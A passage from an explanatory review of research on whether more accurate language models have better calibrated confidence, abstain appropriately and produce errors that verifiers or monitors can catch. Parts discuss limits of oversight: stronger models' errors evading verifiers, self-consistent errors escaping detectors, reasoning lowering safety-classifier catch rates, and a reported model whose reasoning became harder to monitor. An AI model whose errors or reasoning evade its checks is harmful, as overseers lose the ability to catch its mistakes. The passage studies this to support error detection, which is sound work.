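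These results show that the most accurate model in a group can be the worst calibrated. They are weak evidence for a general trade-off, because three of the four models have nearly the same accuracy and the trend depends entirely on Gemini. Lu and colleagues also improved both accuracy and calibration. They trained a small model to find relevant facts in a database and estimate how reliable each one was, then gave both the facts and the estimates to the four larger models. Average F1 rose from 45.8 to 76.5, and average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

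### How researchers obtain the confidence figure

All the accuracy and ECE comparisons above use confidence that the models stated in words or numbers. Stated confidence is easy to collect, even from a commercial model whose internals are hidden, but it depends on how the researcher asks. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for an answer and a confidence figure together, its ECE was 0.28. When they had it assess its own answer in a second step, its ECE was 0.37. That difference is more than half the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other models in their comparison.

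The information in the prompt can matter even more. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same retrieved facts with and without estimates of how reliable the facts were. Leaving out the estimates hardly changed F1 (72.6 with them and 72.5 without), but it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) about sevenfold, from 0.03 to 0.21.

Mei and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt had little effect on their reasoning models' calibration, but that a separate review changed it. A fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in the original reasoning and gave a new confidence figure for the same answer. This improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially the best calibrated of the four models, more overconfident. The review could therefore change which model appears best calibrated, even though the answers stay the same.

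A model's word probabilities are a less useful measure of its confidence when it reasons in writing before choosing an option. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost certain to write "C" next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared these probabilities with the confidence stated by GPT-4o and two Llama models. The probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence, which was often slightly better calibrated. The researchers couldn't make the comparison for o3 or the DeepSeek models because the developers' services did not supply usable probabilities.

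Repeated sampling, or self-consistency, estimates a model's confidence without using its hidden probabilities. It measures how often the model repeats its most common answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. In 11 independent attempts, about 65% will agree with the majority on average, but the majority will be right about 75% of the time, so the measured confidence is too low. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, average agreement is still about 65%, but the majority is right only about 25% of the time, so the measured confidence is far too high.

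Researchers can also vary the input and check whether the answer stays the same. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared such perturbation methods with self-evaluation, in which a model judges its own answer, on questions about tables. Keeping only the highest-confidence answers raised accuracy steeply with perturbation methods but hardly at all with self-evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception among the five models tested, because its stated confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence averaged 88.9%, compared with 95% to 99% for the others. However, the same model was the most overconfident of those in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. A model's overconfidence may therefore not carry over from one task and prompt to another.

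### Newer models on research-level problems

Very hard questions are useful for testing overconfidence, since even the best models get many of them wrong. But a model that is almost always wrong on them can look well calibrated just by giving its answers very low confidence.

This happened in a test by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, who asked recent models to prove 398 theorems from new research papers in theoretical computer science. They measured calibration as the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert-written questions, do. This measure squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE:

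$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

The table lists results for three models at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before answering. For comparison, the last column applies the formula to a model with the same acceptance rate that always claims 0% confidence:

| Model and effort | Proofs accepted | RMS calibration error | Error if always 0% confident |
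|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 18.1% | 0.108 | 0.181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 15.6% | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.1% | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 10.8% | 0.191 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 10.1% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.3% | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 2.0% | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 1.8% | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the fewest accepted proofs and the lowest calibration errors, but those errors are about what it would get by assigning 0% confidence to every proof. Yang and colleagues warn that the low errors don't show that the model can identify its rare successes. GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort has a higher error, but its result is much more informative because the error is far below what it would get by assigning 0% to every proof. GPT-5.5 would have had a lower error if it had assigned 0% to every proof.

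These figures show how pooling models can mislead. Across all eight rows, configurations with higher acceptance rates tend to have worse calibration error (correlation +0.53). Among the five GPT rows alone, they tend to be better calibrated (correlation −0.73). Claude's very low acceptance rate reverses the direction of the correlation in the full table. Because the table includes only three models, neither correlation is a safe guide to other frontier models.

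The acceptance rates may also contain errors, because a panel of three GPT-5.5 judges decided which proofs to accept. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs from a related experiment and found all ten correct, but this small check doesn't show how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

Each increase in reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance rate, but its calibration error first fell from 0.117 to 0.043 and then rose to 0.108. Mei and colleagues found a similarly mixed effect in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, both accuracy and calibration improved. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration worsened by more. The clearest harm was on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where extra reasoning raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2 because the models became more confident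 in their wrong answers.

### Three answers

When models taking the same test differ widely in ability and the weaker ones are overconfident, the more accurate models tend to be better calibrated. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores, because one can easily have twice the calibration error of the other. Anyone choosing between them should measure both models' calibration with the same prompt and check that each does better than it would by stating the same confidence for every answer.

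A single model's accuracy on different tests can predict its calibration on them very well, but the direction of the relationship depends on the model. An overconfident model will usually be worse calibrated on harder tests, while an underconfident one, such as o3 in the results above, may be worse calibrated on easier tests. A user who has seen good calibration on one kind of task should therefore check it again before relying on the model's confidence on another.

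We can't tell from these studies whether a model becomes better calibrated as training makes it more accurate. The studies compare finished models, not checkpoints from one training run, and giving a finished model more time to reason is different from training it further.

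## Can more accurate models tell which of their answers are wrong?

Someone who can't check every answer can start with those in which the model has the least confidence. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, which is what discrimination measures. Calibration matters less here, because choosing which answers to check requires only their order by confidence, not accurate confidence values.

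### Checking the least confident fifth

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and reports low, medium or high confidence in each answer:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 |
| Medium | 25 | 5 |
| High | 47 | 3 |

A reviewer with time for 20 answers checks the low-confidence group and finds 12 of the model's 20 errors. Correcting them raises accuracy from 80% to 92%. Checking 20 answers at random would find four errors on average and raise accuracy to only 84%. The model's AUROC is 0.80.

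If the model had expressed its three confidence levels as 40%, 83% and 94%, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be almost zero. If it had expressed them as 90%, 95% and 99%, its ECE would be 0.16. In both cases, the reviewer would check the same 20 answers and find the same 12 errors.

Ranking answers well by confidence can also make up for lower accuracy. If another model gets 90 of 100 answers right but reports the same confidence in each, checking 20 of them finds two of its ten errors on average. That leaves eight, as many as remain in the less accurate model's answers after review.

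Calibration matters when the user sets a fixed confidence cut-off. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that blocks any code change in which an agent claims to be more than 85% sure of a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure, the team will block many good changes. Reviewing a fixed share of the answers avoids this problem because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

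Calibrated confidence can also hide large differences between answers in practice. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a predictor of whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, were correct, and calibrated it on each topic. Among computer-security answers with confidence scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. But only 50.0% were right when Qwen3-8B's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average score was almost the same for both groups, so a reviewer could not have used it alone to decide which answers to check. Accounting for such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

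### Fifteen agents over two years

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether newer and more accurate agents are better at ranking their own work. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. These were the cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, which has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right.

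Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, the researchers showed the agent the full record of what it had done and asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because people who use commercial models through standard interfaces usually have no access to the models' internal probabilities. They also measured several other aspects of reliability:

| Property | What the researchers measured | Result in newer models |
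|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Whether successes had higher confidence than failures | Better on τ-bench, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts had the same outcome, actions and cost | Outcomes still inconsistent |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | High for failures and formats, uneven for rewording |
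| Safety | Broken rules and the harm they could cause | Fewer broken rules on τ-bench |

On the GAIA benchmark, newer agents were better than older ones at estimating how often they succeed, but no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. A reviewer could therefore estimate the number of errors more accurately, but would get no more help finding them.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. Rabanser and colleagues also plotted how accuracy changes when a user keeps only an agent's most confident results. For most models on τ-bench, the curve looked the same as if the user had picked results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models did modestly better than random. Discrimination started higher there but stalled.

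The researchers' printed formula for AUROC gives another reason to doubt the older agents' scores. It counts the pairs in which a success has higher confidence than a failure and gives no credit for ties, so an agent that reported 95% every time would score zero instead of the usual 0.5. If the researchers' code follows this formula, some of the low scores may come from agents that repeated the same round number, and some of the improvement may come from agents that used a wider range of numbers.

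Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to recognise on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions and the simulated customer reacts to what it does. On GAIA, an agent can find a plausible but wrong web page and get no sign of the mistake. If they are right, how well an agent can tell its successes from its failures depends partly on how much feedback the task provides, so a test in one setting may be weak evidence about another.

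Consistency matters for a different reason. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the researchers score the consistency of its outcomes as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

and average this over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, while three successes out of five score 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task have the same accuracy. Users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks to keep away from it, but users of the inconsistent one can't. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

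The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm. Over the two years, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Some of the gain in reliability may itself come from higher accuracy, because accuracy also affects the predictability score.

### Would enough accuracy solve the problem?

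Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own test because two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They accept that a perfect model would not need such a test, but they expect agents to keep making errors because researchers will keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve.

The point about harder benchmarks is weak for a user whose work stays the same. If an airline's agent improves from 80% to 99% on the airline's own bookings, there are fewer errors to find, even if the agent still fails half of a new test. The GAIA results are a better reply to the objection, because accuracy rose substantially on GAIA and discrimination did not. The τ-bench results give the objection some support, because reliability improved along with capability.

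The two benchmarks cover only a small sample of what agents do. The researchers also ran the models with only one set of software tools on each benchmark, and other tools could change how much an agent notices about its own failures.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

An inconsistent agent is harder to rely on, but its errors can be easier to find. If a model gives two different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, so many error detectors sample several answers and look for disagreement. These detectors miss mistakes that the model repeats every time, and a model that always repeated its mistakes would get a perfect score on the consistency measure used for agents.

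In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) divide models' wrong answers into self-consistent and inconsistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the original answer was wrong, they counted it as a self-consistent error when all 16 answers meant the same thing and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

The researchers counted self-consistent (repeated) and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On SciQ's science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

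For example, suppose a small model makes 800 inconsistent errors and 400 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 200 inconsistent errors and 400 self-consistent ones. A detector that catches every inconsistent error and no self-consistent ones would miss 400 errors from each model, so it would catch 67% of the small model's errors and 33% of the larger model's.

Faulty answer keys could produce a similar pattern, because a model that consistently gives the right answer would be marked wrong each time. Another finding by Tan and colleagues suggests that this is not the main cause. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If most of these "errors" were right answers marked wrong, two capable models should share more of them.

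To measure how hard each kind of error is to detect, Tan and colleagues built test sets that mixed right answers with an equal number of errors of one kind. The table averages their published AUROC scores for four models on SciQ and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in meaning among sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
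| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The poor result for disagreement follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors are wrong answers with no disagreement, while right answers sometimes vary, so a detector based on disagreement will tend to rate these errors as safer than right answers. It is more informative that every other method in the table also does worse on self-consistent errors, including a classifier that the researchers trained to recognise errors from the numbers inside the model as it answers. Adding a second model helps, probably because different models tend to repeat different mistakes.

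These results imply that errors can become harder to detect on average as models grow, even if each kind of error stays as hard to detect as before. The AUROC on a test with both kinds is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. With the error counts in the example above, the AUROC for disagreement would fall from 0.74 for the small model to 0.60 for the larger one. Tan and colleagues did not test newer models or long reasoning, and their largest models date from 2024.

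### When reasoning improves accuracy but not the catch rate

AUROC covers every possible cut-off, but some users can accept only a few of them. A company that screens millions of messages for unsafe content can't accept blocking one harmless message in ten. It has to set a cut-off that almost never flags a harmless message, then measure how many unsafe messages are still caught.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning can lower this catch rate while improving accuracy. They tested the same models with and without written reasoning on detecting unsafe text and on detecting answers that their source documents don't support. They had trained one of the models, a version of Llama 3 8B, to detect unsafe text. When the cut-off allowed false alarms on 1% of safe texts, this model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

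The model looks much better at its default cut-off. With reasoning, it classified 80.6% of texts correctly and caught 76.9% of the unsafe ones, but it also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, it would catch 77 of them and raise 1,515 false alarms. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms to 99, but the model would catch only about 14 unsafe messages with reasoning, compared with 40 without it.

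This happens because reasoning pushes confidence towards the extremes, for wrong decisions as well as right ones. In one example, a model's probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Once many false alarms have near-certain scores, no cut-off can remove them without also removing most of the correctly flagged texts. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes more often had middling scores, which a stricter cut-off could exclude.

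Some of this loss may come from measuring confidence by the probability of the final word, which is close to 1 once the written reasoning has reached an answer. Asking the model to state its confidence isn't a good alternative because, on several test sets, this method caught nothing when the false-alarm limit was 1%, although reasoning modestly improved its results. Combining the scores with and without reasoning worked better, recovering both the higher accuracy and the higher catch rate under strict limits.

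This experiment shows that an increase in accuracy can come with a much lower catch rate at the one cut-off a user needs. It compares two ways of using one model, so it doesn't show that more accurate models in general have lower catch rates.

### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its doubts by not answering. Accuracy treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, which can hide an important difference. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while another gets 48 right, gets 12 wrong and declines the other 40. The model with the higher accuracy gives about four times as many wrong answers, and only a test that counts refusals separately will show this. (A test that gives no credit for declining also rewards guessing.)

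*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about things nobody knows, and others leave out necessary information. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting the background information. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

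Accuracy did not consistently predict this score. More accurate models abstained more often when they should have on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, plausibly because a model with more knowledge is more likely to have an outdated answer. Size made almost no difference either, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score.

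Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, which removes most other differences. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the decline appeared even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of effort were mixed.

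The reasoning models often expressed doubt while they worked but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This suggests that a model can have a low abstention score even when it can recognise that a problem is unsolvable.

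A simple instruction to abstain in certain situations raised scores on AbstentionBench without causing many unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes any underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement shows that the original scores partly reflect how the models interpret users' intentions. The scores are also approximate, because a small Llama model classified the responses as abstentions or answers, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

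Unanswerable questions are also a special case, because a model might detect that a dog's weight is missing from a question and still be unable to tell which of its ordinary factual answers are wrong. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* comes closer to testing for ordinary errors. It lets models answer or delegate each question, then checks whether they delegate the ones they got wrong in an earlier test. Models did much worse when they had to write short answers. Delegating too often was a common mistake, and it can hide an ability to recognise a few likely errors.

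### Acting on a known weakness

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether agents do better when told where they usually fail, using 16 models from eight developers. Each model first answered questions in eight subject areas, and Wang labelled as weak the areas where it scored below its own median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts from different areas. They could attempt a part themselves, use a tool or pass it on.

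Wang's main measure, the confident failure rate, is the share of parts in weak areas that a model attempted on its own and got wrong. Wang reports these averages:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about its scores | 60.0% |
| The model sees its scores in each area | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide what to pass on | 14.3% |

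Showing the models their own scores made no difference, and telling them to use the scores helped only somewhat. Much of the fall in confident failures to 14.3% comes from the definition, since a part that the program hands off can't count as one. A fairer comparison includes the recipient's results on those parts. When the recipient got about half of them right, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

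The program did not recognise individual mistakes. The model would have failed about 61% of the parts the program passed on, close to the 60% failure rate in weak areas as a whole. Methods that used confidence in individual answers did no better. Wang let them pass on the same share of the work, about 48%, and they left confident failure rates of 30% to 32%. Passing on 48% of the parts at random would reduce a 60% failure rate to about 31%. The comparison is rough, because the confidence methods could also pass on parts from strong areas, but it gives no sign that they picked out the errors.

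More accurate models were not much better at avoiding confident failures. In Wang's figures for individual models, the correlation between accuracy on the original questions and the confident failure rate is −0.26. Some negative correlation would be likely even if no model ever passed anything on, because a more accurate model has fewer failures to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 51.3%, and the second-highest confident failure rate, 93.7%. Without it, the correlation would be −0.47, still too weak to rule out chance with 15 models.

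These figures should be treated with caution because they average 66%, while Wang gives an average of 60% for the same condition, and because the study is the work of one independent researcher. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, compared 12 frontier models with 460 people on its MetaLoop benchmark and similarly found that accuracy did not predict how well a model monitors its uncertainty and acts on it. With only 12 models, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship.

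Accuracy was also useful in another way in Wang's experiment, where the outside program relied entirely on each model's past record in different subject areas. That record couldn't identify which answers were wrong, but it showed in which subjects errors were likely. The models made little use of it when they had to decide for themselves.

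## Are the errors of more accurate models harder for another model to catch?

A second model, the verifier, can sometimes catch mistakes that the first model, the generator, doesn't recognise. But companies tend to upgrade both at once, and the effects of the two upgrades can't be separated using the overall catch rate. A fair test therefore changes the generator and keeps the verifier the same.

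### Fifteen models check one another's answers

Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment with GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as both generator and verifier. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

Each model answered every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a model's accuracy by its share of right answers, and a problem's difficulty by the average share across models. They picked eight answers from each set of 64 for checking, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. Each verifier assessed one solution at a time in writing and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

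The verifiers missed strong generators' errors far more often than weak generators' errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Rejection rates also fell for stronger generators in the other two areas and with nearly every verifier. The pattern held with different instructions, with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, and when two Qwen3 verifiers reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

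A detection rate of 17% is worse than tossing a coin, which would reject half of the errors. The verifiers were more lenient with the strong generators, since they also accepted slightly more of their right answers, but leniency can't explain the whole decline. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on that model's work would be at most (100% + 17%) / 2, or about 59%. To score that low on Llama's work, it would have to accept only about half of Llama's right answers, and most acceptance rates in the experiment were above 70%. The verifier was therefore probably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in Qwen3-32B's work than in Llama's.

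### Do strong models simply fail on harder problems?

The decline could still come from the selection effect described earlier. To control for it, Zhou and colleagues measured detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they randomly picked one wrong solution from each generator, and they averaged the results over eight such draws. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B therefore contributed the same number of errors on the same problems.

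The researchers also sorted all the problems into four groups by difficulty. Verifiers accepted more right answers on easier problems, but the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend. If difficulty has little effect on detection, a harder mix of problems can't explain much of the decline. This argument is weaker for newer verifiers, because the two reasoning verifiers caught more errors on easier problems. For those two, the only evidence against that explanation is the comparison on shared problems.

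That comparison answers most of the selection objection, but two doubts remain. The first is that the 17% gives a problem Qwen3-32B gets wrong once in 64 attempts the same weight as one it always gets wrong, while a user would see errors mostly on problems of the second kind. The figure is good evidence that Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions are more convincing, but it isn't an estimate of how many errors would go uncaught in ordinary use.

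The other doubt concerns faulty answer keys, which, as in the earlier example, can make a strong model's errors look harder to catch. To see how much they could matter here, suppose that the verifier rejects 68% of real errors from either model and 10% of right answers, and that the weak model's recorded errors are all real. The share f of the strong model's recorded errors that would have to be right answers is then

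$$f=\frac{0.68-0.17}{0.68-0.10}\approx 0.88$$

Ansari and colleagues found a share that high in physics, but mainly on questions that a model had failed at every attempt, which is a much stricter condition than one failure in 64. Zhou and colleagues also guarded against grading mistakes by rechecking rejected mathematics answers with several other programs and two language models. Faulty answer keys are therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, though they may well exaggerate it.

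### Mistakes that hang together

Zhou and colleagues explain the result by the kind of mistake each model makes. In their example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the solver has to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2, which happens in 1 of 36 cases, or if both pick an odd prime, which happens in 25. The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

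Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly and wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then added up all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the contradiction, calculated 13/18 itself, and rejected the solution.

GPT-4o made a single mistake near the start, when it overlooked the case in which both people pick 2. The rest of its reasoning followed correctly and gave 25/36. The same verifier accepted this solution and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd. The verifier evidently could solve the problem, because it had just done so when checking Llama's answer. But GPT-4o's solution was internally consistent, so the verifier could have found the mistake only by working through the problem independently, which it didn't do this time.

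To see whether the example was typical, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, examine wrong solutions from a pool of 98,782. It looked for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical knowledge, and missing final answers. These surface errors were less frequent in wrong solutions from more accurate generators.

This trend is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Stronger models' wrong solutions differ from weaker models' in many other ways, such as length and style, and the test didn't measure whether surface errors caused verifiers to reject a solution. GPT-4.1-mini might also overlook contradictions in well-written solutions, which would produce the same trend. A more direct test would insert a contradiction into a strong model's wrong solution without changing the answer and measure how many more verifiers rejected it.

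Some experimental evidence supports a simpler version of the idea, that a wrong final answer is harder to catch when it looks more plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B judged trivia answers, including wrong ones planted by the researchers. Its d′, the distance in standard deviations between its assessments of right and wrong answers, was 2.57 for the planted answers that were hardest to tell from the truth, 3.07 for easier ones, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. At those values, a judge equally prone to false alarms and misses would be right about 90%, 94% and 99% of the time. Because the researchers chose the planted answers, differences between generators can't explain the pattern. But the model misjudged even the most plausible answers fairly rarely, so the effect of an answer's plausibility seems much smaller than the decline from 68% to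 17%. A persuasive chain of reasoning may make an error harder to catch than a plausible answer alone does.

Another possible cause is that reasoning models check their work as they go. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found them in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If these checks work at all, they remove the errors that are easiest to notice, and a later verifier sees only what they missed. (A model can write "wait" without checking anything, so the count shows a habit of writing and not how well the checks work.)

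Both explanations predict that polished work will fool people as well as models. Zhu and colleagues did find that stronger models' justifications were less useful to simulated readers, mainly when the answers were wrong. OpenAI also said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### Better solvers are usually better checkers

Higher accuracy also helps when a model is the verifier. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were generally better at judging other models' solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between a verifier's accuracy at solving problems and its balanced accuracy at judging solutions was above 0.9.

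On hard problems, being a better solver improved a model's verification much less. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as verifiers. On the hard knowledge and language questions, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. On the easiest problems, a model's solving accuracy also didn't indicate how well it verified. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

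This is partly because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets a hard problem wrong will reject a right answer. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, its own working contained a mistake. This method can even do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the generator is also wrong, both models choose between the same two wrong options, so by chance they agree half the time and the verifier rejects only half of the errors. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2, or 25%.

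All of the models in that experiment are now old. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on harder problems. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Most of the problems asked for proofs or other open-ended solutions. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, graded 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. The grading took more than 500 hours and included three rounds of review. The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

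The researchers then asked 29 verifiers to judge the same steps. These are the results for some of them:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
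| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The verifiers differ mostly in how many wrong steps they reject, and the weakest called nearly every step correct. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human experts on about 61% of the steps, barely more than the 58% it would have got by accepting everything. Pandit and colleagues note that verifiers that are better at solving hard problems generally rank higher, and suggest that a verifier may need some minimum level of that ability. In this setting, a cheap older model would catch almost none of the errors.

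Even GPT-5 was better at detecting mistakes than at locating them. It rejected 94% of the solutions that contained a mistake, but when asked for the first incorrect step, it was right for 63% of them.

Of the three generators, Claude Sonnet 4 was the least accurate, with only four completely correct solutions out of 72, and its mistakes were the easiest to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced more completely correct solutions. This loosely supports the earlier finding, but there are only three generators, and the comparison doesn't control for which problems each one failed. Steps built on an earlier mistake also count as wrong, so a generator that makes a mistake early can produce many wrong steps that a verifier catches by noticing a single error.

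### Checking a step is easier than writing it

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three generators check its own solutions. On a given problem, a model almost always judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator to identify the generator's errors reliably.

The comparison sets a low bar, however, because the share of steps judged correctly includes the correct steps that the model accepts. If a share r of the steps is correct, and the model has an acceptance rate A and a detection rate D, it judges

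$$rA + (1-r)D$$

of them correctly. A model that accepts every step has A = 1 and D = 0, so this comes to r, exactly the share it wrote correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Take a solution with half its steps correct and apply Claude Sonnet 4's overall rates from the table. Claude would judge 71% of the steps correctly, 21 points more than the share written correctly, and still miss more than half of the mistakes. The result shows that self-checking contains some useful information, which is good news for anyone building a checker, but it doesn't show that the checking is reliable.

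A verifier can also do better by reasoning longer. When gpt-oss-120B went from low to high reasoning effort, the harmonic mean of its two rates rose from 61.5% to 74.6%. (The harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low, so a verifier can't raise it much by accepting everything.) Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. This would be expected if a model tends to miss the same mistakes on every check, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

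### When the checker makes the same mistake

A vote among different models, or a check by a different one, works better only if they make different mistakes. For a verifier that solves each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own, the effect is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that the verifier gets a question right when the generator got it wrong, and s the probability that the two give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An error escapes only if the verifier is wrong too and gives the same answer, so

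$$\text{detection rate}=1-(1-q)\,s$$

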